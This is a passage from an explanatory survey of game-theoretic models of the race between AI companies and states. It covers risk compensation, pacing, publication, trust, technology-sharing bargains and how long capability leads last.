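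Better safety research would reduce the risk less than it could, because racing companies would respond by speeding up. If each month of research produced 25 percent more knowledge and companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Stafford and colleagues found the same risk compensation between states. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety would have a similar effect. Companies would race with all the compute the requirement let them use, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set their speed. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which provides for safety audits, to leave the race about as fast as before.

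### What happens if companies publish everything

In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings as soon as it made them, the companies would slow down to the pace of the common rule without anyone requiring it.

If three companies shared a frontier, one that did extra research would bring its rivals forward as much as itself, so it could no longer pull ahead. The hazard externality would also disappear. A company working separately gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival when it speeds up, but adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add by speeding up together. With a shared frontier, its extra research has a third of the effect on both the arrival date and the hazard. These equal reductions cancel, so the company requires only that a month of delay be worth *r*.

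This result is surprising because people often expect openness to accelerate AI. It holds only if developers publish everything immediately. A company that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race with that research. Gan also leaves out that foreign rivals can read the findings. Releasing a finished AI model for anyone to download falls well short of full and immediate publication, because the developer had its findings to itself while building the model.

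AI Futures Project relies on the same incentive when it proposes that companies publish their safety research. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would be spending its own compute on gains that every competitor shared. The group also sees a drawback, which is that companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, making the experiments less relevant to the most advanced systems.

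### What the numbers rest on

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" while discussing how a government might limit risk. In that example, 75 percent is the chance that AI irreversibly takes over if the takeoff period runs at full speed. The group guesses that a good system of risk limits could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause and uses it to set how productive safety research is in his model.

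He also chooses the 50 percent research share, then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies arrive at it. We therefore can't use the model to conclude that companies would put half of their compute into research. But it does imply that if they did so despite a 75 percent risk, impatience and the hazard externality would be far too weak to explain it, and something like a valuable prize would have to account for the rest.

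A lower risk changes this considerably. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the figure that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100:

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of a month when racing** | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| **Chance of catastrophe under a common rule** | 5.8% | 3.8% |
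| **Research share if speed wins no prize** | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| **Contest's share of the extra danger (average of both orders)** | 65% | 44% |

In the 25 percent case, much weaker competition is enough to make companies race. A year's head start only has to multiply a company's odds of beating a rival by about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the baseline. A common rule still reduces risk during the takeoff period, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

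If the risk is below about 12 percent, companies that put half of their compute into research would go faster than Gan assumes even if speed won them no prize. At a risk of 10 percent, a month of delay is worth 0.63 percent to them, which is less than the 0.75 percent they require when there is no prize. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. These are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which would presumably be more dangerous, but someone who believes the risk is that low doesn't need a commercial prize to explain why companies hurry.

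The calculation also fails for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, where the model can no longer reproduce the 50 percent share. A shorter period puts the same danger into fewer months, so a company that hurries through it avoids more exposure. With a nine-month period, a company whose rivals put 50 percent into research would do better by almost stopping or by going at full speed. If Gan keeps the contest as strong as in the baseline, the companies still race. They go at full speed, finish in seven months and face a 77 percent risk. This case matters because AI Futures Project's own model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months for the takeoff period.

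When Gan doubles the full-speed period to 36 months, a common rule would stretch it to 84 months, with a 4 percent risk. The direction of his result therefore stays the same under many changes to the inputs, but its size depends on numbers nobody has measured. In Gan's model, each company must also choose one research share for the whole period, so it can't save its delay for later. AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when AI is both most dangerous and most useful for safety research.

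### Whether one company's restraint slows the others

A race could slow down without a common rule if restraint spread from one company to the next. *Against racing to AGI* claims that racing encourages an opponent to race, which suggests that holding back might encourage the opponent to hold back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in some environments, welfare can improve when firms use commitment devices to limit their own choices, or when a cautious public developer enters the race.

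Gan calculates what happens if one of three companies commits to a low research share and the other two respond as they like:

| Research share of the careful company | Research share its rivals choose | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three adopt its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The rivals slow down from 50 percent, and the risk falls from 75 percent. But in each case the careful company achieves less than a third of what the same restriction would achieve if applied to everyone. It would also be tempted to break its commitment, because it could improve its odds by speeding up again.

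When one company slows down, its rivals may slow down too, or they may speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution. But with several companies in the race, a little extra speed may also gain it more than before. Gan finds that, for small changes, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the rest of a company's value, where *N* is the number of companies. This threshold is zero with two companies, so the rival always slows down. It is 3 with three companies and 8 with four. If the prize is smaller than that, a company that slows down slightly makes its rivals speed up.

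In Gan's baseline the prize is worth exactly three times the rest of a company's value, so one company's slowdown affects the other two only if it is drastic. The hopeful view is therefore most plausible for a race between two leaders competing for a huge prize. With four or more companies and a modest prize, one company's restraint could be partly self-defeating. These results are all theoretical, and companies might not respond to a rival's restraint as the formulas predict.

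### When a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

A company in Gan's model considers at least part of the danger it creates. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the danger may not affect the decision at all when two players are choosing who deploys AGI first.

Suppose that deployment costs 8 and works safely with probability 0.8. If it fails, each player loses 100, whichever of them deployed. If it works, the first to deploy wins a prize of 20 and the other gets nothing. These numbers are invented, but the payoffs follow the paper's equations:

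- A player that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −12.
- A player whose rival deploys first can expect −0.2 × 100 = −20.

Deploying first is better by 8. The expected loss of 20 from a catastrophe appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the difference. If each player lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, the two results would be −192 and −200, and deploying first would still be better by 8.

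In this example, a player wants to be first once the prize exceeds 10. If it deployed only when it expected a gain, it would wait until the prize exceeded 35. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the prize exceeded 60. The "suicide region" described earlier lies between 10 and 35. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe raises the second threshold from 35 to 60 and the third from 60 to 110, but leaves the first at 10.

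The paper concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race just by convincing the players that AI is more dangerous than they thought. It might even speed the race up. If a player believes that its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70 percent chance, deploying first reduces its expected loss from a catastrophe by 10. This exceeds the cost of 8, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Greater fear of a catastrophe would make it more eager to go first.

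The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that if a player doesn't deploy now, a rival will immediately deploy an equally dangerous system. That may be realistic in the last days of a close race, but if the rival needs another six months, safety research gets six more months too. Suppose this raises the chance of safety from 80 to 90 percent. A player that waits and comes second can then expect −10, which is better than the −12 from deploying first. If the payoff from a catastrophe were −1,000, waiting would give −100 and deploying −192, so in this case a worse catastrophe would be a stronger reason to wait. The paper includes part of this point in its prediction that a leader will become more cautious if it can verify that its rival won't be ready for a long time.

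Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy first. If the second player gets a quarter of it, the prize has to reach 20 instead of 10 before anyone wants to deploy first. If the players share it equally, neither has a reason to be first.

### Racing until somebody stops

The risk of catastrophe can deter a firm from advancing if the firm can reduce that risk by holding back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at the same speed and decide only when to stop for good. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Once both have stopped, the risk ends, and they keep earning money from the technology they have built.

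An example with the same proportions as one of theirs shows how far the firms would go. Suppose another month of development raises a firm's profits by 3 percent by improving its products. If its rival has just stopped, the firm gains another 5 percent by taking the rival's customers. The hazard starts at 2 percent a month and grows by about 4 percent of its own size every month.

If the firms could decide together, they would stop when the hazard reached 3 percent, because neither takes customers from the other while both advance. That would happen after 10 months, with a 22 percent chance that disaster had already struck. But a firm that continues alone gains 8 percent a month, so at that point each firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does. Continuing alone stops being worth the risk only when the hazard reaches 8 percent, after 35 months, and by then there is a 78 percent chance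 that disaster has already struck.

Neither firm goes beyond that point if each can see at once when the other stops. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too, since the rival no longer gains by continuing alone. Fudenberg and Koh also find an earliest possible stopping point, where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. In the example, this comes after 19 months, when the chance of disaster is 44 percent. In the equilibrium they compute for these proportions, both firms stop at the later limit.

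The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma between the 10th and the 35th month, and in an assurance game afterwards. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too. We can't tell from their remarks which game their companies are in, because in both games the firms do better if they all hold back than if they all race.

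The outcome past the later limit depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If the news is slow enough, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped would lose customers and remain in danger while its unsuspecting rival carried on. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, however, the news would have to take about 15 times as long to arrive as the disaster. Stopping together is so much better than racing that even a small chance of the rival responding in time makes it worthwhile to stop. When news travels fast, the firms race past the limit only briefly, each hoping that the other will stop first.

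Mistrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm fears that its rival is a type that never stops. In the same numerical example, with news taking on average twice as long as the disaster, the result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, willing firms may stop at once or race until disaster.
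- Above about 17 percent, endless racing between two willing firms becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 percent trust, its probability is at most about 4 percent.

Surprisingly little trust is needed, again because a joint stop is so valuable in this example. But the 4 percent applies only if both firms are in fact willing to stop. If either is not, the disaster happens anyway.

Faster news can make cooperation harder. A firm that gets news quickly loses little by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. At a trust level of about 8 percent, somewhat faster news eliminates the equilibrium in which willing firms stop at once. Much faster news restores it, because a firm that stops first can then expect a willing rival to follow almost immediately.

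All of this assumes that the danger ends when development does. If existing systems remain dangerous, as in Gan's model, stopping doesn't remove the hazard firms have already created. Only the hazard's rate of growth then gives them a reason to stop, so a severe but steady hazard doesn't restrain them at all. Suppose another month of development would permanently add 0.1 percentage points to the monthly hazard, and firms discount the future by 1 percent a month. If the hazard is already 1 percent, the extra month must raise profits by more than 5 percent to be worthwhile. If the hazard is already 9 percent, a rise of just over 1 percent is enough, because the firms have less expected future profit to lose.

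## The view that shared danger restrains rivals without a rule

A firm that can slow down and speed up again has more ways to avoid a disaster than one that can only stop for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two such firms would hold back to protect their own profits. No rule binds the firms, and they ignore the harm a disaster would do to other people. They may still slow down, depending on how dangerous it is to outrun safety research and on what each firm expects the other to do.

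### A safety threshold that moves

The model has a *safety threshold*, the highest level of AI capability that people know how to handle. Safety research raises it at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm goes above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing AI stays above the threshold until safety research catches up.

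Firms that race always develop at top speed. When firms that pace are level, they move forward together with the threshold. If one is behind, it develops at top speed until it catches up, and the leader decides when to slow down to let it do so.

As an invented example, suppose a year of top-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 30 percent and lowers its rival's by 20 percent. Suppose also that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and that the hazard above the threshold is constant. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace, they develop at half speed and their profits grow by 5 percent. Pacing lowers each firm's profit growth by 5 percentage points and removes the hazard, so it is worthwhile if the hazard is at least 5 percent a year.

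In general, let *a* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and *b* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Joint pacing pays more than joint racing when the hazard *h* satisfies

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*)

If the hazard is 8 percent and the firms discount future profits by 20 percent a year, joint pacing is worth 6.7 years of today's profits and joint racing is worth 5.6.

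The more the firms gain from progress, the greater the hazard needed to justify pacing. If joint racing raised profits by 30 percent a year instead of 10, the hazard would have to be 15 percent. Faster safety research lowers the hazard needed. If safety research moved at 80 percent of top speed, pacing firms would give up so little growth that a hazard of 2 percent would be enough. In Gan's model, better safety research made the companies speed up and lose part of the benefit. The pacing firms here also speed up, but they stay within the threshold.

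### Why firms may race when pacing pays more

At a hazard of 8 percent, both firms do better if they pace jointly, but neither has a reason to slow down alone. If the firms are level and B always races, B's AI determines the danger, so A would give up profits by slowing down without making anyone safer.

A firm that is ahead can do more to limit the danger, because its own AI determines the danger. If it is at the threshold and slows to half speed, it avoids the hazard until the follower catches up, but it gives up half of the 30 percent growth from its own progress, or 15 percentage points. The follower races either way, so the harm from the follower's progress doesn't affect the leader's choice. The leader therefore slows down alone only if the hazard exceeds 15 percent, or (1 − *g*)*a* in general.

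This gives three ranges:

| Hazard above the threshold | Which strategies can be an equilibrium | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 5%** | Only racing | Either firm gains by leaving a joint pace |
| **5% to 15%** | Racing or pacing | Each firm's best choice depends on the other's |
| **Above 15%** | Only pacing | A leader slows down even if the follower keeps racing |

Firms are also less willing to pause if AI is already far above the threshold, because they would give up a lot of growth and remain in danger while they wait. With a hazard of 8 percent, level firms pause only if safety research will catch up within about 19 months. Otherwise they race forever, even under the pacing strategy. With a hazard of 15 percent, they are willing to wait about three and a half years. Nobody has measured how far real AI systems are from the threshold, so we can't tell whether the leading companies are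 close enough for this kind of restraint.

Firms may also agree on something riskier than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that if a firm's own progress raises its profits by more than its discount rate plus the hazard, both firms can sometimes do better by taking turns developing above the threshold. The example meets this condition, since 30 percent exceeds 20 plus 8. Two firms could therefore cooperate and still endanger everyone else. In the model, however, a disaster costs the firms only their profits. If their managers also cared about the people it would harm, pacing would be easier to sustain.

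### What hidden progress does to pacing

Pacing in the middle range depends on each firm's fear that cheating will make its rival start racing. Companies use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may notice the cheating late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly switches from half speed to full speed can build a lead during the delay, and it keeps that lead when its rival starts racing too.

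With the numbers used above, the paper's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| **5%** | None |
| **6%** | 8 months |
| **8%** | 2 years and 2 months |
| **10%** | 4 years |
| **15% or more** | Any |

Secrecy does the most damage when pacing is only slightly better than racing. If the hazard is well above the minimum, hiding a model for a few months doesn't bring enough extra profit to justify a race. But these figures are probably optimistic, because the calculation assumes that a hidden model causes no danger until its developer releases it. A company that uses such a model for its own research may face the danger much earlier.

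For this version, Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding test of equilibrium, which requires only that no firm would want to change its plan at the start. By that test, joint racing can persist at any hazard, because a firm that is neither ahead nor behind still can't remove the danger by slowing down alone. Greater openness makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it.

They suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. An outside organization such as METR, which evaluates AI models, could place staff inside each firm to track what that firm has built. A firm that intends to pace would have reason to accept this, because a rival that can see its progress has less to fear.

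### Why two models of states disagree

States have more at stake than profits, and researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether this makes states more careful. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents the RAND model mentioned earlier, in which two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. Exactly one of them builds AGI, and if either accelerates, both face a greater risk of catastrophe.

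Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that builds it and 40 to the other. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from one half to three quarters, which is worth 15 to it. If the shared cost is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country can expect 60, although both could have expected 70 with careful development.

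If the shared loss is 20, a country with a careful rival expects 70 from care and 65 from acceleration. The race is now an assurance game, and both countries may be careful. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is still better by 15, because the rival has already caused the whole shared loss.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful model. Two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make it safe. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If a pausing state wins, it faces no such risk. A state gains 1 if it wins safely and 0 if its rival does, and both lose *C* in a catastrophe.

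In one version with level states, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time. If a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good (*C* = 2), a state can expect:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| **Race** | 0.45 | 0.13 |

This is again an assurance game. If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. If it is above about 8.9, both pause, and each would pause even if the other raced. Between those values, both states racing can be an equilibrium, and so can both pausing.

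The two models' results are therefore more similar than their titles suggest. In both, a small catastrophe leads to a race and a larger one makes restraint possible. The results differ when the catastrophe is extremely bad, because the models make different assumptions about who causes it. Abraham and colleagues assume that any country that accelerates creates the full danger, even if it loses the race, whereas Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions matter. In the second model, a state that pauses against a racing rival still wins 18 percent of the time, and those victories are safe, so pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent. If *C* is large enough, that reduction is worth more than the better odds of winning that come from racing. If the losing side's haste were just as dangerous, the upper limit of 8.9 would disappear, and no catastrophe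 would be bad enough to make a state pause alone.

The hopeful result also depends on what "pause" means. In this model, if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely. The 0.50 in the table is each state's chance of being the one that builds it. A permanent ban would give neither state that prize, so the result supports very careful development more than it supports giving up superintelligence.

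Restraint becomes easier if the loser also benefits or if luck plays a larger part. If the loser receives 30 percent of the prize, the two limits fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the states are twice as uncertain about how capability translates into victory, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and they cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This evidence does little to show whether *C* is close to the required level. A government can open a safety institute and still believe that losing the race would be worse. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title.

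### What changes when states can respond

Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts many rounds, any of which may bring AGI. In such a race, if one country accelerates, a rival can punish it by accelerating too.

The example with a shared cost of 10 was a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries would race if they chose only once. Suppose instead that they choose repeatedly, AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and careful and fast development earn the same until it does. If either country accelerates, both will do so from the next round on. A country that cheats gains 15 only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, so its average gain is 1.5. It also loses 10, because AGI will now be dangerous whenever it arrives. Since the loss is larger than the gain, both countries can remain careful.

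This cooperation breaks down if the chance of AGI in a single round exceeds two thirds. A round is the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Careful development could therefore last for years and then collapse when each side thinks AGI might arrive before the other can react. It could also collapse if AI research became so fast that a few months of cheating decided the race.

### Whether racing serves a state's own interests

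Advocates of racing usually assume that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption and argue that racing is therefore self-defeating.

If a state were building a superintelligence that could overcome nuclear deterrence, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. Rivals who didn't understand what superintelligence would do wouldn't have that reason, but they also wouldn't be racing to build it. Secrecy could protect the project, but its energy use, suppliers and staff would be hard to hide. Rivals might hold back if they expected to win, but then the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety. If rivals could steal the research, the state would lose much of its lead, but preventing theft would give them more reason to attack.

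The same military assumption makes loss of control more likely. AI would probably have to improve very quickly to give one state such an advantage before others caught up, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think this could destroy the democracy that an American project would be meant to defend.

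*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing leaves too little time for safety research and for society to adapt. New laws, treaties and changes in public institutions take a long time, and better AI can't speed them up much. The paper adds that a small lead may not bring military dominance.

The best reply is that a rival may race regardless of what the state does. A state that held back would then still face most of the danger, and would also risk domination by the rival. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race. It argues that such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state that holds back can make its rival less likely to race.

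The argument depends heavily on that second claim. In the paper's revised payoffs, a state that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races. A state that holds back gets 3 if its rival also holds back and 0 if its rival races. For any fixed choice by the rival, racing is therefore at least as good as holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The paper's numbers are meant only as a ranking, but they can illustrate how much influence a state would need over its rival. Suppose the rival is 90 percent likely to race if the state races. Racing then gives the state an expected payoff of 1.2. Holding back is better only if it reduces the rival's probability of racing to less than 60 percent.

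According to the paper, which appeared in 2025, governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. This is evidence that a full race between states had not begun, but it doesn't show how much one state's restraint would influence the other. Someone who thinks China will pursue superintelligence regardless can accept nearly all of the paper's claims about the dangers and still favor racing.

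### A bargain that enforces itself

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that a leader might persuade a follower to stop racing by sharing technology. The follower would give up its attempt to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the balance of power. In return, whenever the leader made a new discovery, it would share an older one. The follower would keep advancing without paying for research, and the distance between the two would stay the same. The leader would keep only the final breakthrough to itself.

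The leader becomes certain to win, and both sides face fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new technology. If the leader stops sharing or the follower resumes its research, both go back to racing, and that threat holds them to the bargain without a court or a world government.

Paying the follower to stop racing wouldn't work as well as sharing technology with it. A follower that received one large payment could take it and continue racing. If the leader paid in installments, it would stop once it was so far ahead that the follower was no longer a threat. A follower that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to resume the race, so the leader always has a reason to keep its promise.

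The bargain may require a particular distance between the two sides. In one example, each period of research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, and one discovery in ten leads to transformative AI:

| Distance between the two | Follower | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One discovery** | Prefers to race | Accepts the bargain | Race |
| **Two discoveries** | Accepts the bargain | Accepts the bargain | Sharing |
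| **Three or more** | Accepts the bargain | Prefers to race | Race |

A follower that is very close would rather try to win than accept a bargain, and the leader won't pay off a follower that is too far behind to be much of a threat. This pattern occurs when ordinary advances in AI are valuable enough to keep even a distant follower in the race and a lot depends on who wins. If ordinary advances are worth less, a distant follower may accept a bargain or drop out without one. If they are worth too much, no bargain is possible at any distance.

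Stafford and Trager find that a bargain can survive even if the two sides can't monitor each other perfectly. They compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build such weapons, and only nine have. But they acknowledge that military alliances also discouraged countries from building them. Egypt and Ukraine, two of their examples, also weren't competing with the United States for world leadership, so it is much less clear that China would accept permanent second place.

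In AI, a leader may also have little left to offer, because followers already learn a lot from leaders through distillation and published research. And although nobody has to enforce the bargain, somebody has to propose it and the rivals have to agree on what to share, so it is less likely to arise by itself than a simple slowdown.

### When a worse catastrophe makes rivals more careful

These models seem to differ on whether fear of a catastrophe can slow a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, discussed in the previous section, the damage does not affect the decision to deploy first, but in the models of Fudenberg and Koh and of Roussel and colleagues, more danger can end the race.

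The difference lies in how much a player can reduce the danger by holding back. If it can lower the probability of a catastrophe by one percentage point, a cost of 1,000 gives it a reason worth 10 to do so. The models make different assumptions about a player whose rival keeps racing:

| Model | What holding back achieves | Can greater danger make the player hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| ***Strategic Preemption*** | Nothing, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system | No |
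| **Abraham and colleagues** | Nothing, because the rival has already created the full danger | No |
| ***Cooperating against Catastrophe*, level firms** | Nothing, because the rival's AI determines the danger | No |
| ***Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader at the threshold** | Removes the danger until the follower catches up | Yes |
| **Roussel and colleagues** | Lowers the risk in proportion to the player's chance of winning | Yes |

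Greater danger restrains a player more if its rival will respond to restraint with restraint, because holding back may then remove the whole danger instead of a small part of it. This is why there is a middle range in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, even though a firm level with its rival can't achieve anything by holding back alone.

Fudenberg and Koh vary how likely a disaster is, but in their model a disaster always costs the firms all their future profits. The model therefore doesn't show whether a firm would become more careful if it learned that a disaster would kill a billion people instead of a million. A firm that cares only about its profits would treat the two cases alike, because it would lose all its future profits in both.

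### What happens when rivals disagree about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. But in both groups' models, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the less worried player often seems to decide what happens.

Suppose one of the two level firms in the earlier example puts the hazard at 8 percent a year and the other puts it at 3 percent. The less worried firm prefers joint racing to joint pacing, so no offer of restraint from the other will make it slow down. The more worried firm can't reduce the danger alone and will race too, although it expects to be worse off than under joint pacing. The most reckless developer also sets the pace in Polborn's model, but there the developers differ in how much they want to win, while here they need only disagree sincerely about the evidence.

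The outcome depends partly on who is ahead. Suppose one state in Roussel and colleagues' model has a lead large enough to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. This leader will pause even if its rival races, as long as its *C* is above about 1.4. The follower will race against a paused leader until its own *C* reaches about 3.6. If *C* is 2 for both, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader's pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, but it also lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 percent. If the leader is less worried than the follower, it may not pause, and this reduction may never happen.

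Rivals can race even when they agree about the danger. If both firms put the hazard at 8 percent but each thinks the other puts it at 3 percent, each expects the other to race, so both do. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows what the other believes and knows that the other knows this. A competitor's public warnings may not be enough to create it. Even a firm that plans to race would like to frighten its rivals into slowing down, so they have some reason to discount its warnings.

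### How rivals could settle on pacing

When racing and pacing are both equilibria, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* doesn't predict which the firms will choose. As in any assurance game, that depends on whether they trust each other.

How much trust pacing requires depends on how long cheating stays hidden. Suppose a firm in the example with an 8 percent hazard considers two plans. It can race from the start, or it can pace until it sees its rival racing and then race too. If its rival is choosing between the same plans, the model's payoffs imply that pacing is the better choice when the firm thinks its rival will pace with at least this probability:

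| Delay before a firm sees its rival's progress | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| **One month** | 6% |
| **Six months** | 31% |
| **One year** | 55% |

Pacing could survive a delay of more than two years at this hazard if the firms already trusted each other completely. But a much shorter delay can stop them from starting, because a firm that paces first may lose profits it never recovers.

A worse catastrophe can also reduce how much states need to trust each other before pausing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state level with its rival should pause at *C* = 2 if it thinks the rival is at least 79 percent likely to pause. At *C* = 5, a 20 percent chance is enough. Near the lower end of the range in which both outcomes are possible, a small doubt is therefore enough to start a race, while near the upper end even suspicious rivals may hold back.

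Public statements could help rivals form the right expectations. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. A firm that wants to pace has a reason to say so, since this may persuade others to join in. But a firm that intends to race would say the same thing. With a delay of six months, it can expect 5.8 years of today's profits if its rival paces at first, compared with 5.6 if its rival also races from the start. Giving outside evaluators access is more convincing, because a firm that is secretly racing would find that harder to do.

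A leader could also slow down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader goes back to racing and ends up only 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed down. The loss is small because the hazard in this example is close to the level at which a leader would slow down anyway. At lower hazards the loss is larger, and in every case the leader has to give up its lead before it finds out whether the follower wanted to pace or just to catch up.

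## How long leads last, and the view that there is nothing to win

In the models described so far, the winner of an AI race gets some kind of prize. Arbel and Tokson doubt that there is one. The space race had a clear end, when Americans landed on the Moon, but a country that builds better military AI than its rival gets only a temporary advantage. It could make that advantage permanent only by conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening to annihilate it. Arbel and Tokson think that politicians who want this should say so openly.

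They also argue that a leader helps its followers advance. Once a company proves that a new method works, its rivals don't have to find that out themselves, and they can often copy much of the method. By contrast, leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

In some businesses, early leaders stay ahead through *network effects*, which make a product more useful as more people use it. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a customer gains little from other people's use of the same AI model and can switch to a cheaper or better one. Arbel and Tokson concede that both sides have strong arguments about whether AI companies will find some other lasting advantage.

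A temporary lead can still be worth a lot of money. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion, even though they think the Chinese open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind that revenue. So a company may have good reason to race even if it has to regain its lead every few months.

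### When a short lead could be decisive

Someone who thinks there is something to win can reply that a lead of a few months would be enough at the right moment. In Gan's baseline, if a company finished the takeoff period three months before its rival, the rival would have made only half of the progress by then.

Arbel and Tokson answer that self-improving AI systems will probably run into diminishing returns because hardware and electricity will limit them. Followers would then catch up soon after their own systems reached the same stage. They add that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't on networks that an AI could attack, so even a very advanced AI might not remove the threat of retaliation.

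These answers are reasonable but speculative, and Arbel and Tokson accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. Their main objection to racing for it is that nobody knows how to control it. That may be a good reason not to race, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to win. Their argument that no prize exists is more convincing for today's AI than for the systems the most committed racers have in mind.

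### Three ways to put a lead in months

The research organization Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150.

The top score has been rising by about 15 points a year, or 1.25 points a month. In December 2025, OpenAI's best model scored 155.1 and Google's best scored 153.1. At that rate, the 2-point gap was 1.6 months of progress (2 ÷ 1.25). Epoch's recent estimate is 14 points a year, which would make the gap 1.7 months.

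Release dates can give a very different answer. On April 23, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. The best Anthropic model on the index was Opus 4.7, with 155.9. We can measure Anthropic's distance from OpenAI on that day in three ways:

- The gap of 5.8 points was worth 4.6 months of progress at the usual rate.
- OpenAI had first passed Opus 4.7's score two and a half months earlier.
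- Anthropic overtook GPT-5.5 Pro less than seven weeks later, when it released Claude Fable 5.

The first figure is the highest because OpenAI had just improved much faster than usual. Only the last figure measures how long the follower took to reach the leader's level, and nobody could have known it in April.

### What released models leave out

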